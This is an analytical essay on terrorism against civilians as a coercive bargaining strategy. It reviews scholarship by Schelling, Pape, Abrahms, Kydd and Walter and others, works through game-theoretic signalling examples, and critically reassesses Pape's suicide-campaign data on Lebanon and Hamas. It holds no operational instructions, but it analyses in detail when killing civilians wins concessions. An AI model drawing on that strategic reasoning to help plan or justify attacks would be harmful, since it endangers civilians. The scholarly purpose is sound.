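# Terrorism against civilians as a coercive bargaining strategy: how it is meant to work and how often it succeeds

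## What it means to coerce a government by killing civilians

Some armed groups kill civilians to change what a government does. The Irish Republican Army bombed London pubs and shopping streets hoping to make Britain give up Northern Ireland. The political scientists Kydd and Walter, in *The Strategies of Terrorism*, interpret the attacks of September 11, 2001, as partly an attempt by al-Qaida to make supporting Israel and Saudi Arabia more harmful to the United States. Scholars often treat such violence as a form of bargaining in which the group offers to stop killing in exchange for something only the government can grant. Published success rates run from about half to almost zero. Pape (2003), in *The Strategic Logic of Suicide Terrorism*, counted concessions after six of eleven completed suicide campaigns, while Abrahms (2006) found that 28 groups on the American government's list of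 foreign terrorist organisations had achieved three of their 42 aims.

This kind of coercion involves three parties. The attackers make a demand and threaten more killing. The target government decides whether to grant the demand, and any policy change in the direction the attackers want is a concession. The civilians are bystanders, people the attackers harm or threaten in order to influence someone else. They usually cannot grant the demand themselves, as when attackers kill bus passengers to make a government withdraw its army.

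Killing civilians to coerce a government is more like taking hostages than mugging someone, because the people harmed are not the ones who decide whether to give in. It therefore depends on how much the government cares about the victims, which may be little. The German bombing of London in 1940 terrified the people under the bombs, but for Winston Churchill's government the raids were largely a problem of late trains and frightened workers, and a few casualties were not going to change its decisions. The example comes from the economist Thomas Schelling's *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of a 1966 book on military threats that later work on terrorism draws on heavily.

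### Coercion and brute force

Schelling distinguishes brute force from coercion. A strong enough army can use brute force to seize a province or destroy an enemy force, whatever the enemy wants. Coercion means threatening or inflicting harm to get another party to change its behaviour, and that party can still refuse. Schelling illustrates the difference with unarmed combat. A fighter can knock a man out with a blow, but to make him walk to jail the fighter needs a hold that hurts until he goes. A government has to withdraw its troops, free prisoners or redraw a border itself, so a group that wants these things and cannot seize them has to change what the government is willing to do.

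The same killing can be brute force or coercion, depending on its purpose. Gunmen who massacre villagers because they want the land empty are using brute force, however much terror they spread. If they massacre one village so that the government will withdraw from the rest, they are attempting coercion. Purposes are often mixed, and revenge is frequently one of them.

Schelling argues that harm can coerce only if the target expects it and can avoid it by complying. The pressure therefore comes from the threat of further attacks. Conceding cannot bring back the dead, so past deaths matter to the bargain mainly as evidence of what the group will do later. A threat works best when nobody has to carry it out, as when a kidnapper collects a ransom and returns the victim unhurt.

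Coercion works only if the target can avoid the harm by complying. The government must therefore understand what the attackers want and believe that the attacks will stop if it gives in, a belief called assurance. A person who expects to die whatever he does has no reason to obey. Schelling adds that the two sides' interests cannot be wholly opposed. If the attackers value the deaths for their own sake, they have no reason to stop once the government concedes. A bargain is possible only if the attackers care more about the concession than about the killing, and if conceding would hurt the target less than the attacks it would otherwise suffer.

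### Why a weak group has to rely on punishment

Coercion can weaken a target's will to resist in two ways. Punishment inflicts harm until the target would rather give in than keep resisting, as when bombing makes city life unbearable. Denial leads the target to give in by making resistance militarily hopeless, as when bombing wrecks the army's supply lines so that the front is bound to collapse.

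States that coerce other states can usually choose between punishment and denial because, as Pape points out, they are nearly always stronger than their targets. They can begin with punishment, move on to denial and, if the target still refuses, win the war. He cites the Allied bombing of Germany, the American bombing of North Vietnam in 1972 and the 1991 war against Iraq. A terrorist group is weaker than its target and cannot credibly threaten conquest, so it is left with punishment. Even the Tamil Tigers of Sri Lanka, in Pape's judgement the strongest military force among the groups that used suicide attacks, never had a real chance of holding all the territory they claimed. Schelling had made a similar point about the Jewish militants in Palestine in the late 1940s, who could not expel the British but could make staying painful.

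The argument holds for most groups, but not for all groups at all times. Pape's evidence ends in 2001. Twenty years later the Taliban, who had used suicide bombers for much of their war, took Kabul by force. A group that at first can only punish may grow into an army. If it then wins, the victory is little evidence of how much its attacks on civilians contributed.

Killing soldiers can also be a form of punishment. Pape counts it as one when it cannot lead to a meaningful victory on the battlefield. A truck bomb that kills conscripts in their barracks may leave the military balance unchanged but still make a government wonder whether the deployment is worth the deaths. The choice between punishment and denial is therefore separate from the choice between civilian and military targets, though research on success rates often conflates the two.

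### Which killings count as terrorism

Terrorism here means deliberate violence against civilians by a non-state group, intended to influence a wider audience. A campaign is a series of attacks by one group, or by cooperating groups, in pursuit of a stated political demand. A guerrilla campaign is a non-state campaign aimed mainly at soldiers, police and other agents of the state. Many groups attack both civilians and agents of the state, so the label depends on which they attack more often.

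A single attack puts pressure on a government only if the government expects another, so success is best judged by campaign. Pape counts attacks as a campaign when one group or several cooperating groups carry them out, they cluster in time, the group publicly justifies them by a specific political goal, and the targets bear some relation to that goal. Of the 188 suicide attacks he found between 1980 and 2001, only nine were not part of a campaign.

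Scholars disagree about what "terrorism" means. Merari, in *Terrorism as a strategy of insurgency*, complained that the word had become a term of abuse and that people applied it to things with very little in common, including groups attacking states, states oppressing their own citizens, and states attacking one another. Goodwin (2006) compared several representative definitions and found that most included the deliberate use of violence to influence an audience but otherwise differed.

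In many civil wars, rebels kill villagers whom they suspect of informing for the government, and scholars disagree about whether this is terrorism. The political scientist Virginia Page Fortna excludes these selective killings from her definition and counts only indiscriminate attacks on civilians, such as a bomb in a market. Kydd and Walter define terrorism as any violence against civilians by non-state actors for political goals, which includes killing informers. Both definitions are defensible. Informers are civilians, and rebels kill them to influence others. But these killings mostly serve to frighten other villagers into obedience and may put no pressure on the government at all. They are also so common in civil wars that a definition which includes them counts nearly all rebels as terrorists and leaves few groups to compare them with.

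The choice of definition affects how often terrorism appears to succeed. If a rebel army shoots fifty suspected informers, never bombs a market and wins its war, its win counts as a success for terrorism under the broad definition, but as a win for a group that didn't use terrorism under Fortna's.

Pape and Abrahms also differ on how to treat attacks on soldiers. Pape defines terrorism by the fear it is meant to cause in an audience and does not require civilian victims, so he counts the 1983 truck bombing that killed 241 American servicemen in their Beirut barracks. Abrahms calls a group "civilian-centric" only if it attacks civilian targets more often than military and diplomatic ones. He credits Hezbollah with driving the peacekeepers out of Lebanon but classes it as a guerrilla group. The American withdrawal therefore raises the success rate of suicide terrorism in Pape's study and of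 guerrilla warfare in Abrahms's.

### When a government should concede

For the target, in Pape's formulation, the question is whether the concession is worth more than the costs that the coercion imposes. That comparison leaves out two things. The attacks may continue after the government has given way, and other groups may conclude from its example that violence pays. With both included, the government concedes if

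expected harm after refusing − expected harm after conceding > value of what it gives up + cost of encouraging others

The left side is the harm the government avoids by conceding, and the right side is what it loses by conceding. All four terms are in whatever common unit the government uses to weigh lives, money and political trouble against one another. Harm is measured as the government feels it, and includes the burden of the guards, walls and reprisals that come with refusing. If the group that won the concession attacks again to win more, those attacks count as harm after conceding, because the last term covers only other groups.

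Suppose a government would lose 100 by making the concession and another 20 by encouraging others, while refusing would bring harm of 150. If conceding ends the harm, the government loses 120 instead of 150, so it concedes. If conceding only halves the harm, the government loses 120 and still suffers harm of 75, for a total of 195, so it refuses. The attackers are equally destructive in both cases, but their promise to stop is worth less in the second.

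With these numbers, the government will concede only if it expects the harm afterwards to be below 30. If it thinks the group will either stop completely or carry on exactly as before, it must put the chance of stopping above 80 percent, so it would concede nothing to a group it thought 75 percent likely to stop.

No cabinet actually makes this calculation. Ministers disagree about every term, voters may punish a leader for looking weak regardless of what the concession is worth, and governments often grant part of a demand. The rule is still useful for identifying why a campaign fails, since any of the four terms can be the reason.

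In the example, a group fails if refusing its demands would bring less than 120 in harm, even if the government fully trusts it. Pape notes that terrorists can do only moderate damage compared with even a small war between states, and the government can reduce that damage further. Kydd and Walter cite the barrier Israel built along the West Bank and Gaza, which makes attacks harder to carry out and so reduces the harm that refusing brings.

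Attacks are less likely to coerce a government that doubts conceding will end them. In October 1995, after Hamas had suspended its suicide attacks on Israel, one of its leaders, Mahmud al-Zahar, said in a statement quoted by Pape that the movement would never recognise Israel but that a truce might hold "for days, months, or years". A government that hears this can hardly expect conceding to end the harm. More violence is a poor remedy. If conceding would only halve the harm, refusing has to bring harm of more than 240 before the government gives in, compared with 120 if conceding would end it. The extra killing may also make the attackers' promise less credible, because Abrahms argues that governments infer from attacks on their civilians that the group wants to destroy their society, whatever it says it wants. If he is right, attackers who raise the harm a government expects from refusing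 also raise the harm it expects after conceding.

States will endure a great deal of violence rather than concede something they regard as vital. If the value of the concession rises from 100 to 140, the government refuses even if conceding would end the violence for good. American firebombing killed more than 85,000 people in Tokyo on its first night in March 1945, according to Pape, yet months of further conventional bombing of Japanese cities did not bring a surrender. The United States, by contrast, had only a marginal interest in Lebanon in 1983, and Kydd and Walter think this is why it left. Low stakes make coercion more likely to succeed, but they also make its success harder to interpret. A government that already partly wants to leave a territory may do so after a few attacks, and nobody can be sure that it would have stayed without them.

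**Fear of encouraging others.** If the loss the government expects from encouraging other groups rises from 20 to 60, its total loss from conceding reaches 160 and it again refuses. The fear has some basis. Israel's withdrawal from southern Lebanon in May 2000 was a gain for Hezbollah, but according to Kydd and Walter, Hamas saw it as a sign of weakening resolve and was encouraged for the uprising that began that September. They suggest that a government can limit the damage by conceding on inessential matters and fighting hard over important ones, so that other groups do not mistake one retreat for a general policy. The loss from a concession therefore depends partly on how many other groups have demands of their own, which the attackers do not control.

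## How attacks are meant to wear a government down and signal strength

If a government will give up a territory after three years of bombings, both sides would have been better off had it done so at the start, because the group would have kept the members it lost and the government's citizens would have been spared the attacks. If terrorism is a form of bargaining, we need to explain why the two sides do not settle before the killing begins.

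Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, addressed this puzzle for wars between states and showed that under very broad conditions some settlement exists that both sides would prefer to a risky and costly fight. Lake (2002), in *Rational Extremism*, restates the reasoning in a form that also fits armed groups. Suppose a group and a government dispute a territory, and a fight would on average leave the group with a share q of it. Fighting costs the group a and the government b, measured in shares of the territory. The group will accept anything above q − a, and the government will offer anything below q + b. If q is 30 percent, a is 5 percent and b is 10 percent, both sides prefer any share for the group between 25 and 40 percent to fighting. A stronger group can expect a larger share, but this moves the range of acceptable deals up without eliminating it.

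Fearon finds essentially two reasons why rational leaders might miss that range. The first is private information. The group knows its size, its funds and how long it is willing to go on, while the government has to guess. The government cannot rely on what the group says, because a weak group gains by claiming to be strong. The second is a commitment problem, in which both sides can see a good deal but at least one cannot bind itself to it. For example, a group that has won one province may use the province's recruits and money to demand the next. This is the problem of assurance again, and violence does little to solve it.

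Lake doubts that either reason is the main one for groups like al-Qaida. Extremists, as he uses the word, have aims that few people even in their own society share and that they lack the power to achieve, so they reject every deal within the current range. They attack to move the range, mainly by drawing retaliation so harsh that moderates come over to their side. Suppose the attacks raise the share that the group could expect from a later fight from q to p. The best deal available today is q + b, and the attacks cost a, so they pay if

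p > q + b + a

With the numbers above, p has to exceed 45 percent. Lake infers that a small shift will often be enough, because the attackers lose little by fighting. Al-Qaida lost nineteen men on September 11. But the required shift also depends on b. The more a fight would hurt the government, the better the deal the group could have had without one, and the larger the shift the group needs. Lake also assumes that the government's best offer stays fixed. A government that foresaw the shift could offer more, or hold back the retaliation that produces it. His account therefore fits best when the government does not foresee the effects of its own response.

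### Five strategies, of which attrition is the plainest bargain

Kydd and Walter build on the problem of private information. Had al-Qaida announced on September 10, 2001, that it would kill 3,000 Americans unless the United States left Saudi Arabia, they argue, the threat might have caused concern but would not have had the impact of the attacks. Talk is cheap, so a group that wants people to believe in its strength has to send a costly signal, an act that reveals strength or resolve because a weak or irresolute party would be less likely to pay for it. They describe five strategies that work this way:

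- Attrition persuades the government that the group can go on inflicting serious harm until the policy changes.
- Intimidation persuades the population that the group will punish disobedience and that the government cannot stop it.
- Provocation draws a harsh response that turns people against the government.
- Spoiling wrecks negotiations by making the government distrust the group's more moderate rivals.
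- Outbidding wins supporters from rival groups through a show of greater resolve.

A group can pursue several strategies at once. Attrition is the closest to coercion as Schelling described it, because the group offers the government an end to the harm in return for a concession. *Do the Means Match the Ends* contrasts attrition, which improves a group's bargaining position, with provocation, which improves its military position so that it can eventually take what it wants by force.

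In an attrition campaign, each attack harms the target and makes the threat of further harm more believable. Yahya Ayyash, who made bombs for Hamas, wrote to its leaders in the early 1990s that they needed to "make the cost of the occupation that much more expensive in human lives". Kydd and Walter expect the outcome to depend on three features of the target.

How much a government cares about the disputed issue matters most, as it did when the United States left Lebanon. Kydd and Walter thought Israel withdrew from southern Lebanon in 2000 because the buffer zone was not worth the burden of occupation, but that it was unlikely to leave East Jerusalem under the same pressure. The American response to September 11 does not fit this pattern neatly. The United States invaded Afghanistan and Iraq, but it also withdrew its soldiers from Saudi Arabia two years after the attacks, as al-Qaida had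 demanded. Kydd and Walter list this withdrawal among terrorism's successes and also note that the troops left for Iraq. If the soldiers moved to a neighboring country, the withdrawal did little to meet a demand for less American power in the region.

The more freely a government can retaliate, the more damage the attackers suffer during a campaign. Israel has the military means to expel the Palestinians, but it depends on European and American support, which would collapse if it tried. This constraint makes a long campaign less damaging for Palestinian groups. A government also needs to be able to find its enemy. Israel assassinated Hamas's founder, Ahmed Yassin, and then his successor, Abdel Aziz Rantisi, while the United States took almost ten years after September 11 to find Osama bin Laden. When the issue is too important to concede, Kydd and Walter recommend retaliating against a group's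 leaders, followers and assets, but they warn that imprecise retaliation harms civilians and may bring the group new recruits.

Sensitivity to losses is harder to observe, so groups infer it. They may look at whether the target is a democracy, which party is in power, and how the government has treated other groups. Kydd and Walter suggest that groups may prefer to attack when a dovish party governs, hoping for larger concessions. Past retreats are the most visible clue. Mahmud al-Zahar of Hamas said in October 2005 that armed struggle had driven Israel out of the Gaza Strip in less than five years and that Palestinians should do the same in the West Bank. A Hamas leader had good reason to claim credit, so his statement is better evidence of what the movement concluded than of why Israel left.

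Bin Laden drew a similar lesson and got it wrong. In his 1996 declaration of war, he mocked the United States for leaving Lebanon after the Beirut bombing, Aden after two explosions, and Somalia after some American soldiers were killed in Mogadishu. He concluded from these retreats that the United States lacked the will for a long fight. But the American stake in Lebanon had been small, and an attack on New York and Washington was bound to matter more. Kydd and Walter think he may also have expected to be safe from invasion in Afghanistan because it is landlocked and hard to conquer.

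Beirut and southern Lebanon were also campaigns against soldiers, so they say little about whether killing civilians wears a government down.

Lake's more basic objection is that a group that knows it is weak is unlikely to start a war of attrition, because such a war is a contest in using up resources. One possible answer is that endurance depends on how much each side cares as well as on its resources. That makes attrition more plausible for groups fighting over a homeland, and *Terrorism as War of Attrition* (Sánchez-Cuenca 2004), which studies the IRA and the Basque separatists of ETA, limits its claims to terrorism in the name of national liberation. Another answer is that the government may not know the group is weak.

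### What an attack tells the government

If governments and terrorist groups knew everything about each other, most threats of terrorism would be empty. Ghosh, Gratton and Shen (2013), in *Terrorism*, show this with a simple game. A group threatens to attack unless the government hands something over. Once the government has refused, attacking would only leave the group worse off. The government therefore refuses, and the group does not attack. The result is the same if the game is repeated a fixed number of times, because the threat is empty in the last round, therefore also in the round before it, and so on back to the first. The threat can work only if the government suspects that the group would attack anyway.

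In Lapan and Sandler (1993), *Terrorism and signalling*, the group knows how many resources it has, but the government does not. According to the later summary of the model in Sandler and Arce (2003), *Terrorism & game theory*, a fully informed government would concede immediately to a group strong enough to force its surrender eventually, and would suffer no attacks. A group that knew it was too weak would either give up or use all its resources at the outset.

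The government does not know how strong the group is, and the game has two periods. In the first, the group chooses how much of its resources to use on attacks. The government observes the attacks, revises its estimate of the group's strength, and either concedes or resists. If it resists, the group has only its remaining resources for the second period. A weak group can imitate a strong one by attacking heavily at first, but if the bluff fails, it has little left. In the equilibrium that Sandler and Arce describe, the government concedes to any group whose first attacks exceed a threshold. Some of these groups are weaker than they look, so the government sometimes regrets conceding, but it still prefers this policy to never conceding.

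A simplified version with one attack and invented numbers shows how such a mistake comes about. A strong group would inflict 200 in future harm and a weak one 40. Conceding costs 100 and ends the attacks. If the government thinks the group is strong with probability s, it expects refusal to bring harm of

200s + 40(1 − s) = 40 + 160s

This exceeds 100 when s is above 0.375. Before any attack the government puts s at 0.3, expects harm of 88, and refuses.

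Now suppose that strong groups attack with probability 0.9 and weak ones with probability 0.4. If an attack comes, Bayes' rule gives the new estimate:

(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.4) = 0.27 / 0.55 ≈ 0.49

After the attack, the government expects about 119 in harm if it refuses, so it concedes. As in Schelling's account, the attack works by changing what the government expects. If no attack comes, the estimate falls to about 0.07 and the government keeps refusing.

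The group is still slightly more likely to be weak than strong, so about 51 of every 100 concessions the government makes under these conditions go to weak groups. It loses 100 with each of these concessions, when it would have lost only 40 by resisting. Conceding is nevertheless the right choice given what the government knows. Its expected loss is 77.8 if it concedes only after an attack, compared with 88 if it always refuses. With perfect intelligence, it would concede only to strong groups and lose 58 on average. Knowing the group's true strength would therefore reduce its expected loss by 19.8, mostly because it would no longer concede to weak groups. Sandler and Arce argue more generally that intelligence is valuable because it reduces this regret.

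The example takes the groups' behaviour as given, but weak groups that see attacks winning concessions have a reason to attack more often. If they attacked with a probability of about 0.64 instead of 0.4, an attack would raise the government's estimate that the group is strong only to 0.375. Conceding would then be no better than resisting, so the government would gain nothing over always refusing. If every weak group attacked, an attack would slightly lower the estimate, to 0.28, and the government would refuse. An attack is therefore informative only if weak groups are held back, for example by the risk of losing people and money they can't replace.

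In Overgaard (1994), *The Scale of Terrorist Attacks as a Signal of Resources*, the government chooses how hard to retaliate, whereas in Lapan and Sandler's model it chooses whether to concede. A group gains by seeming well resourced because the government then retaliates less. To prove its strength, a strong group has to attack on a larger scale than it would if the government already knew its strength, because weak groups could copy a smaller attack. Overgaard also finds equilibria in which the government learns nothing about the group from its attacks but still softens its retaliation. In both cases, the government does worse than it would with full information.

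### When a group would rather look weak

Both models assume that a group wants to look strong. Hendel (2012), in *Look like the innocent flower, but be the serpent under't*, shows that this depends on the group's goal. In his model the group wants to grow, attacks bring in recruits, and the government bases its counter-terrorism spending on how large it thinks the group is. A large group may then imitate a small one so that the government leaves it alone while it prepares something bigger. Hendel's examples include German right-wing terrorists who murdered foreign shop owners and never publicly claimed the killings. The government may even do best to spend more after a quiet period than after a small attack, because a small attack suggests that the group lacks the resources for a large one. The absence of attacks, which was reassuring in the worked example, might therefore be a reason to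 worry when facing a group like Hendel's.

A government may be unsure of a group's type as well as its strength. In *Terrorist Signalling and the Value of Intelligence* (Arce and Sandler 2007), the government does not know whether the group is politically motivated or militant. It can regret conceding to a political group that would not have attacked again, or resisting a militant one that then escalates. *Terrorist Spectaculars* (Arce and Sandler 2010) finds that different types of group carry out spectacular attacks, so the government cannot tell from past attacks how militant a group is.

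Ghosh and colleagues model uncertainty about resolve on both sides. The group may be a fundamentalist type that will attack until it wins, and the government may be a tough type that will never concede. Each attack makes the government think the group is more likely to be fundamentalist, and each refusal to concede makes the group think the government is more likely to be tough. A group is less likely to start a conflict with a government that has a tough reputation, but once the first attack has happened, that reputation no longer improves the government's expected outcome. The model also predicts that religious groups fight more frequent but shorter wars than secular ones. That prediction depends on treating religious belief as a sign of commitment, and the evidence offered for it is anecdotal.

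In more recent models, the government's uncertainty plays a larger part in causing the violence. In Spaniel (2019), *Rational Overreaction to Terrorism*, the government does not know how much sympathy a group's audience has for the cause. Weak groups sometimes attack to appear strong, and the government sometimes responds with a large operation to counter the bluffing, even though it knows it may be overreacting. A policy that discourages weak groups from imitating strong ones can therefore benefit a group that wanted the overreaction.

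Di Lonardo and Dragu (2021), in *Counterterrorism Policy in an Uncertain World*, find that an attack is more likely to succeed when the government expects a group with little capacity for violence than when it expects a capable one. This seems to be because the government takes weaker precautions when it expects a weak group. If so, an attack's success depends partly on the government's earlier estimate of the group, which the worked example does not account for. A government that treats every successful attack as proof of strength will overestimate groups that succeeded because its precautions were weak.

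### What has to hold for the signal to work

In these models of concession, the government knows what it would have to concede. Real demands are often less clear, so even an attack that is excellent evidence of strength can leave the government unsure what the group would accept. Lake notes that the attackers of September 11 issued no demands beforehand, and bin Laden's aims ran from an American withdrawal to the destruction of Israel and fundamentalist government across the Islamic world. A government that believes withdrawal alone would end the attacks faces a very different choice from one that believes the group wants all of these things. Governments may also misread plainly stated demands, as Abrahms argues they do.

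The worked example also assumes the government expects all the harm to stop if it concedes. If it expects a quarter of the harm to continue, it should concede only if it puts the probability that the group is strong above about 0.58. The attack in the example raised the government's estimate to 0.49, so it would no longer win a concession. Proof of strength may add to the government's doubt that conceding will end the harm, because a strong group can more easily return with a new demand.

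Coe, Schram and Yoo (2024), in *Terrorism Works, for Its Supporters*, suggest a way around the difficulty. In their model, the people who fund and shelter the group want a modest change of policy, while the group wants a larger one but will not attack without their support. The government can therefore stop the attacks by offering just enough to satisfy the supporters, even though the group still wants more and has promised nothing. When everyone knows everyone else's aims and costs, the government makes this offer at once and no attacks occur, so Fearon's puzzle of why they happen remains. Adding uncertainty to the model can produce both support and attacks. They acknowledge that some real groups can attack without support, because they have savings or income from crime, or take what they need from their former supporters by force. Against such a group, a concession that satisfies its supporters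 may not end the violence.

Finally, the example fixes the harm of conceding at 100, but an attack may raise it. Angry voters may see concessions as rewarding murder, and a territory that few of them cared about may become a matter of national honour. In the example, the attack raises the expected harm of refusing from 88 to about 119, so if anger raises the harm of conceding to 120, the government refuses. A more destructive attack might convince the government that the group is certainly strong, but the expected harm of refusing cannot rise above 200. If anger pushes the harm of conceding above that, the government still refuses.

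## Suicide campaigns and the claim that they win concessions

If attacks put pressure on a government by changing what it expects to happen next, suicide attacks should be unusually persuasive. Pape used this idea to build the best-known case that terrorism works, and he gives three reasons why suicide attacks should coerce better than other kinds.

Suicide attacks kill more people than other terrorist attacks. The 188 that Robert Pape found between 1980 and 2001 killed an average of 13 people each, excluding the attackers and the victims of September 11, while terrorist incidents as a whole killed fewer than one. He calculated that suicide attacks made up 3 percent of incidents and caused 48 percent of deaths, but those percentages don't match his totals of 4,155 incidents and 3,207 deaths, which come from State Department reports. The 188 attacks are 4.5 percent of the incidents, and even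 without September 11, 187 attacks averaging 13 deaths would account for about three quarters of the deaths. The mismatch probably arises because the State Department counted only international terrorism, which would leave out most bombings in domestic wars such as Sri Lanka's. Suicide attacks are surely deadlier than average, but these figures don't reliably show by how much.

A suicide attack is also a costly signal. No threat of punishment could have deterred the attacker, so the public has to expect others like him. Pape contrasts Timothy McVeigh, who bombed a federal building in Oklahoma City in 1995, with the September 11 hijackers. Americans had some reason to hope that McVeigh's capture and conviction would deter people who shared his views, but they had no such reason after the hijackers died in their own attack. Groups strengthen the signal by honouring dead attackers as martyrs,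 which makes it more believable that others will volunteer.

The problem with this argument is that the person who dies is not the one who bargains. The leaders who send bombers usually survive, and Mahmud al-Zahar of Hamas said in 1995 that his movement had to weigh the benefits and drawbacks of continuing. A recruit's death may therefore be better evidence of the supply of recruits than of the leaders' resolve. Suicide attacks can still hurt the group, however. Pape thinks they alienate moderates in its own community, which a group with shallow support could not withstand.

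Finally, groups that use suicide attacks can make people fear escalation by breaking norms. They can do more damage than expected, hit targets that had seemed off limits, or recruit from parts of society that nobody was watching. All three of Pape's reasons concern the harm a government expects if it refuses, and none gives it more reason to believe the group's promise to stop. For that, he relies on the groups' record, observing that announced ceasefires usually held for at least some months.

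### Eleven campaigns and six concessions

Pape searched a database of world news for every attack in which the attackers killed themselves, and grouped almost all of them into 16 campaigns. Eleven of these had ended by December 2001. The table gives his figures for those eleven, and its death counts exclude the attackers. The PKK is the Kurdistan Workers' Party, which fought the Turkish state.

| Group and dates | Demand | Attacks | Killed | What the government did |
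| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hezbollah, Apr–Dec 1983 | United States and France out of Lebanon | 6 | 384 | Withdrew completely |
| Hezbollah, Nov 1983–Apr 1985 | Israel out of Lebanon | 6 | 96 | Withdrew partly |
| Hezbollah, June 1985–June 1986 | Israel out of its security zone in Lebanon | 16 | 179 | No change |
| Tamil Tigers, July 1990–Nov 1994 | A Tamil state | 14 | 164 | Negotiated |
| Tamil Tigers, Apr 1995–Oct 2000 | A Tamil state | 54 | 629 | No change |
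| Hamas, Apr 1994 | Israel out of Palestine | 2 | 15 | Withdrew from part of Gaza |
| Hamas, Oct 1994–Aug 1995 | Israel out of Palestine | 7 | 65 | Withdrew from part of the West Bank |
| Hamas, Feb–Mar 1996 | None (retaliation for an assassination) | 4 | 58 | No change |
| Hamas, Mar–Sept 1997 | Israel out of Palestine | 3 | 24 | Released a Hamas leader |
| PKK, June–Oct 1996 | Kurdish autonomy | 3 | 17 | No change |
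| PKK, Mar–Aug 1999 | Release of its jailed leader | 6 | 0 | No change |

Pape counts concessions in six of 11 suicide campaigns, a higher success rate than he gives for military and economic coercion by states, which he says works less than a third of the time.

He wanted to explain why groups kept choosing suicide attacks, so he counted concessions that their leaders could reasonably have believed the attacks had won. He considers only three of the six concessions clearly due to pressure from the group: the two withdrawals from Lebanon and the talks with the Tamil Tigers. Three out of 11 is 27 percent, which is no better than his figure for states. The sample is also small. Even if the 11 campaigns were independent trials, the 95 percent confidence interval for a success rate of six in 11 would run from about 23 to 83 percent, and a third is well within that range.

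The deadlier campaigns did not do better either. The six that preceded concessions killed 748 people in total, and the other five killed 883. The Tamil Tigers killed 629 people in five years and won no concessions, while Israel left part of Gaza after Hamas had killed 15. Differences in the harm inflicted can't explain this pattern, but what each government was asked to give up and what it already intended to do may help explain it.

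### Lebanon, 1983 to 1985

The American withdrawal from Beirut is Pape's strongest case. In April 1983 a bomb at the American embassy killed 63 people, and in October two more killed 241 American servicemen and 58 French soldiers in their barracks. The Marines left the following February. President Ronald Reagan explained in his memoirs, which Pape quotes, that "we couldn't stay there and run the risk of another suicide attack". His concern about future attacks fits Schelling's account of coercion, and his own explanation is better evidence than the timing of the withdrawal. But he also had other reasons to withdraw. The Lebanese army, which the Marines were supporting, collapsed in early February 1984, and the American stake in the country was small.

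The attacks also continued after the departure. Pape's list for this campaign includes a bomb that killed 14 people at the American embassy in Beirut in September 1984, about seven months after the Marines left.

Israel's retreat from most of southern Lebanon in 1985 is harder to credit to suicide attacks. Pape writes that it was widely understood as a result of Hezbollah's pressure, but he grants that Hezbollah also used conventional attacks and that the suicide attacks' contribution is open to question. The Israeli cabinet approved a staged withdrawal in January 1985. Pape lists only two suicide attacks in this campaign up to that point, and they killed 55 people. The other four came between March and June, when the army was already pulling out. Guerrilla warfare as a whole may well have driven Israel back, but suicide attacks were a small part of it.

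Hezbollah then tried and failed to force Israel out of the six-mile strip it had kept along the border. Thirteen of the 16 suicide attacks in that campaign hit the South Lebanon Army, a Lebanese militia allied with Israel, and only one hit an Israeli patrol. Most of the deaths probably mattered less to the Israeli government than the deaths of its own soldiers would have.

Israel stayed in its strip of southern Lebanon for 15 years. When it finally left in 2000, Palestinian leaders took this as proof that suicide attacks work. Ramadan Shallah of Palestinian Islamic Jihad credited "jihad and martyrdom" and argued that the chances of victory were better in Palestine than they had been in Lebanon. Pape calls such lessons reasonable, but this one seems mistaken, because guerrillas had won that victory with almost no suicide attacks. His list contains only one by Hezbollah in Lebanon between the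 end of 1986 and the Israeli departure.

### Hamas and the Oslo deadlines

Pape treats the Hamas campaigns as the crucial test because Israel had already promised to withdraw, which is an obvious rival explanation for its withdrawal. In the Oslo Accords of September 1993, Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization agreed that Israeli forces would begin to leave the Gaza Strip and Jericho on December 13 and finish by April 13, 1994. Israel missed both dates. The negotiators could not agree on whether Israel could pursue suspects into Palestinian areas or on the size of the Palestinian police force. Israel proposed a limit of 1,800, and the Palestinians wanted 9,000.

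Hamas bombed the Israeli towns of Afula on April 6 and Hadera on April 13. On April 18 the Israeli parliament voted to withdraw, in effect accepting the Palestinian position on both disputed points, and the army left within weeks.

Hamas had not offered to stop its attacks in return for Israel's withdrawal. It had announced five attacks in revenge for the killing of 29 Palestinians by an Israeli settler in Hebron that February, and it dropped the last three only when Israel agreed to leave sooner than expected. The case that the bombings hastened the withdrawal therefore rests largely on statements by Prime Minister Yitzhak Rabin. On the day of the second bombing, he said that the only response was "to accelerate the negotiations". Pape takes this as an admission that the attacks were working. But Rabin called it a response to "the enemies of peace", and Hamas opposed the accords, so he may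 have meant that he would not let bombers wreck a deal he wanted. Rabin's speech to parliament on April 18 supports Pape better, because he said there that ruling a foreign people "exacts a painful price" and that every bus and every home was a target. The Israeli scholar Efraim Inbar, whom Pape quotes at length, says the attacks at first pushed Rabin to speed up the talks but also increased the pressure at home to freeze them.

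The sequence in 1995 looks more like coercion. After four more suicide attacks, Israel agreed on March 29 to begin leaving West Bank towns by July 1. Islamic Jihad struck once more in April, and then the attacks paused. Israel then announced that it could not start before April 1996, because roads that would let settlers bypass the towns were not ready. Bombings in July and August killed 11 people, and Hamas complained in August that its restraint had only let the July deadline pass. In September Israel agreed to leave in December even though the roads were still unfinished, and it did.

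According to al-Zahar himself, the Palestinian Authority disagreed and had told Hamas that its attacks were obstructing the withdrawal. Israeli spokesmen often made the same complaint, but Rabin contradicted them. When an interviewer asked why he would leave towns from which attackers might still come, he replied, "What is the alternative, to have double the amount of terror?" He pointed out that every bomber had come from an area under Israeli control. Rabin seems to have expected separating the two populations to make Israelis safer whether or not Hamas kept any promise. If so, a government may make a concession to attackers it does not trust at all, provided the concession itself makes attacks harder or less likely.

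The short calm ended after Israel killed the Hamas bomb-maker Yahya Ayyash in January 1996. Hamas then carried out four bombings in little more than a week, killing 58 people. It announced no particular demand, so it is odd to count the campaign as a failed attempt at coercion.

Counting Israel's release of Sheikh Ahmed Yassin in 1997 as a success is just as odd. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu answered that year's bombings by authorising the assassination of a Hamas leader in Jordan. The attempt failed, the Jordanians captured the Israeli agents, and Israel freed Yassin to get them back. Pape finds no evidence that Hamas attributed the release to anything but American and Jordanian pressure, yet he counts it among the six concessions.

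### What Pape thought suicide attacks could not win

Pape calls most of these gains modest and potentially revocable, a weaker claim than the phrase "suicide terrorism pays" might suggest. While Israel was leaving parts of Gaza and the West Bank, the settler population there almost doubled. Abrahms puts the increase higher, at 167 percent, and concludes that the campaigns won only tactical victories. The Sri Lankan government held talks with the Tamil Tigers for about five months without conceding a state.

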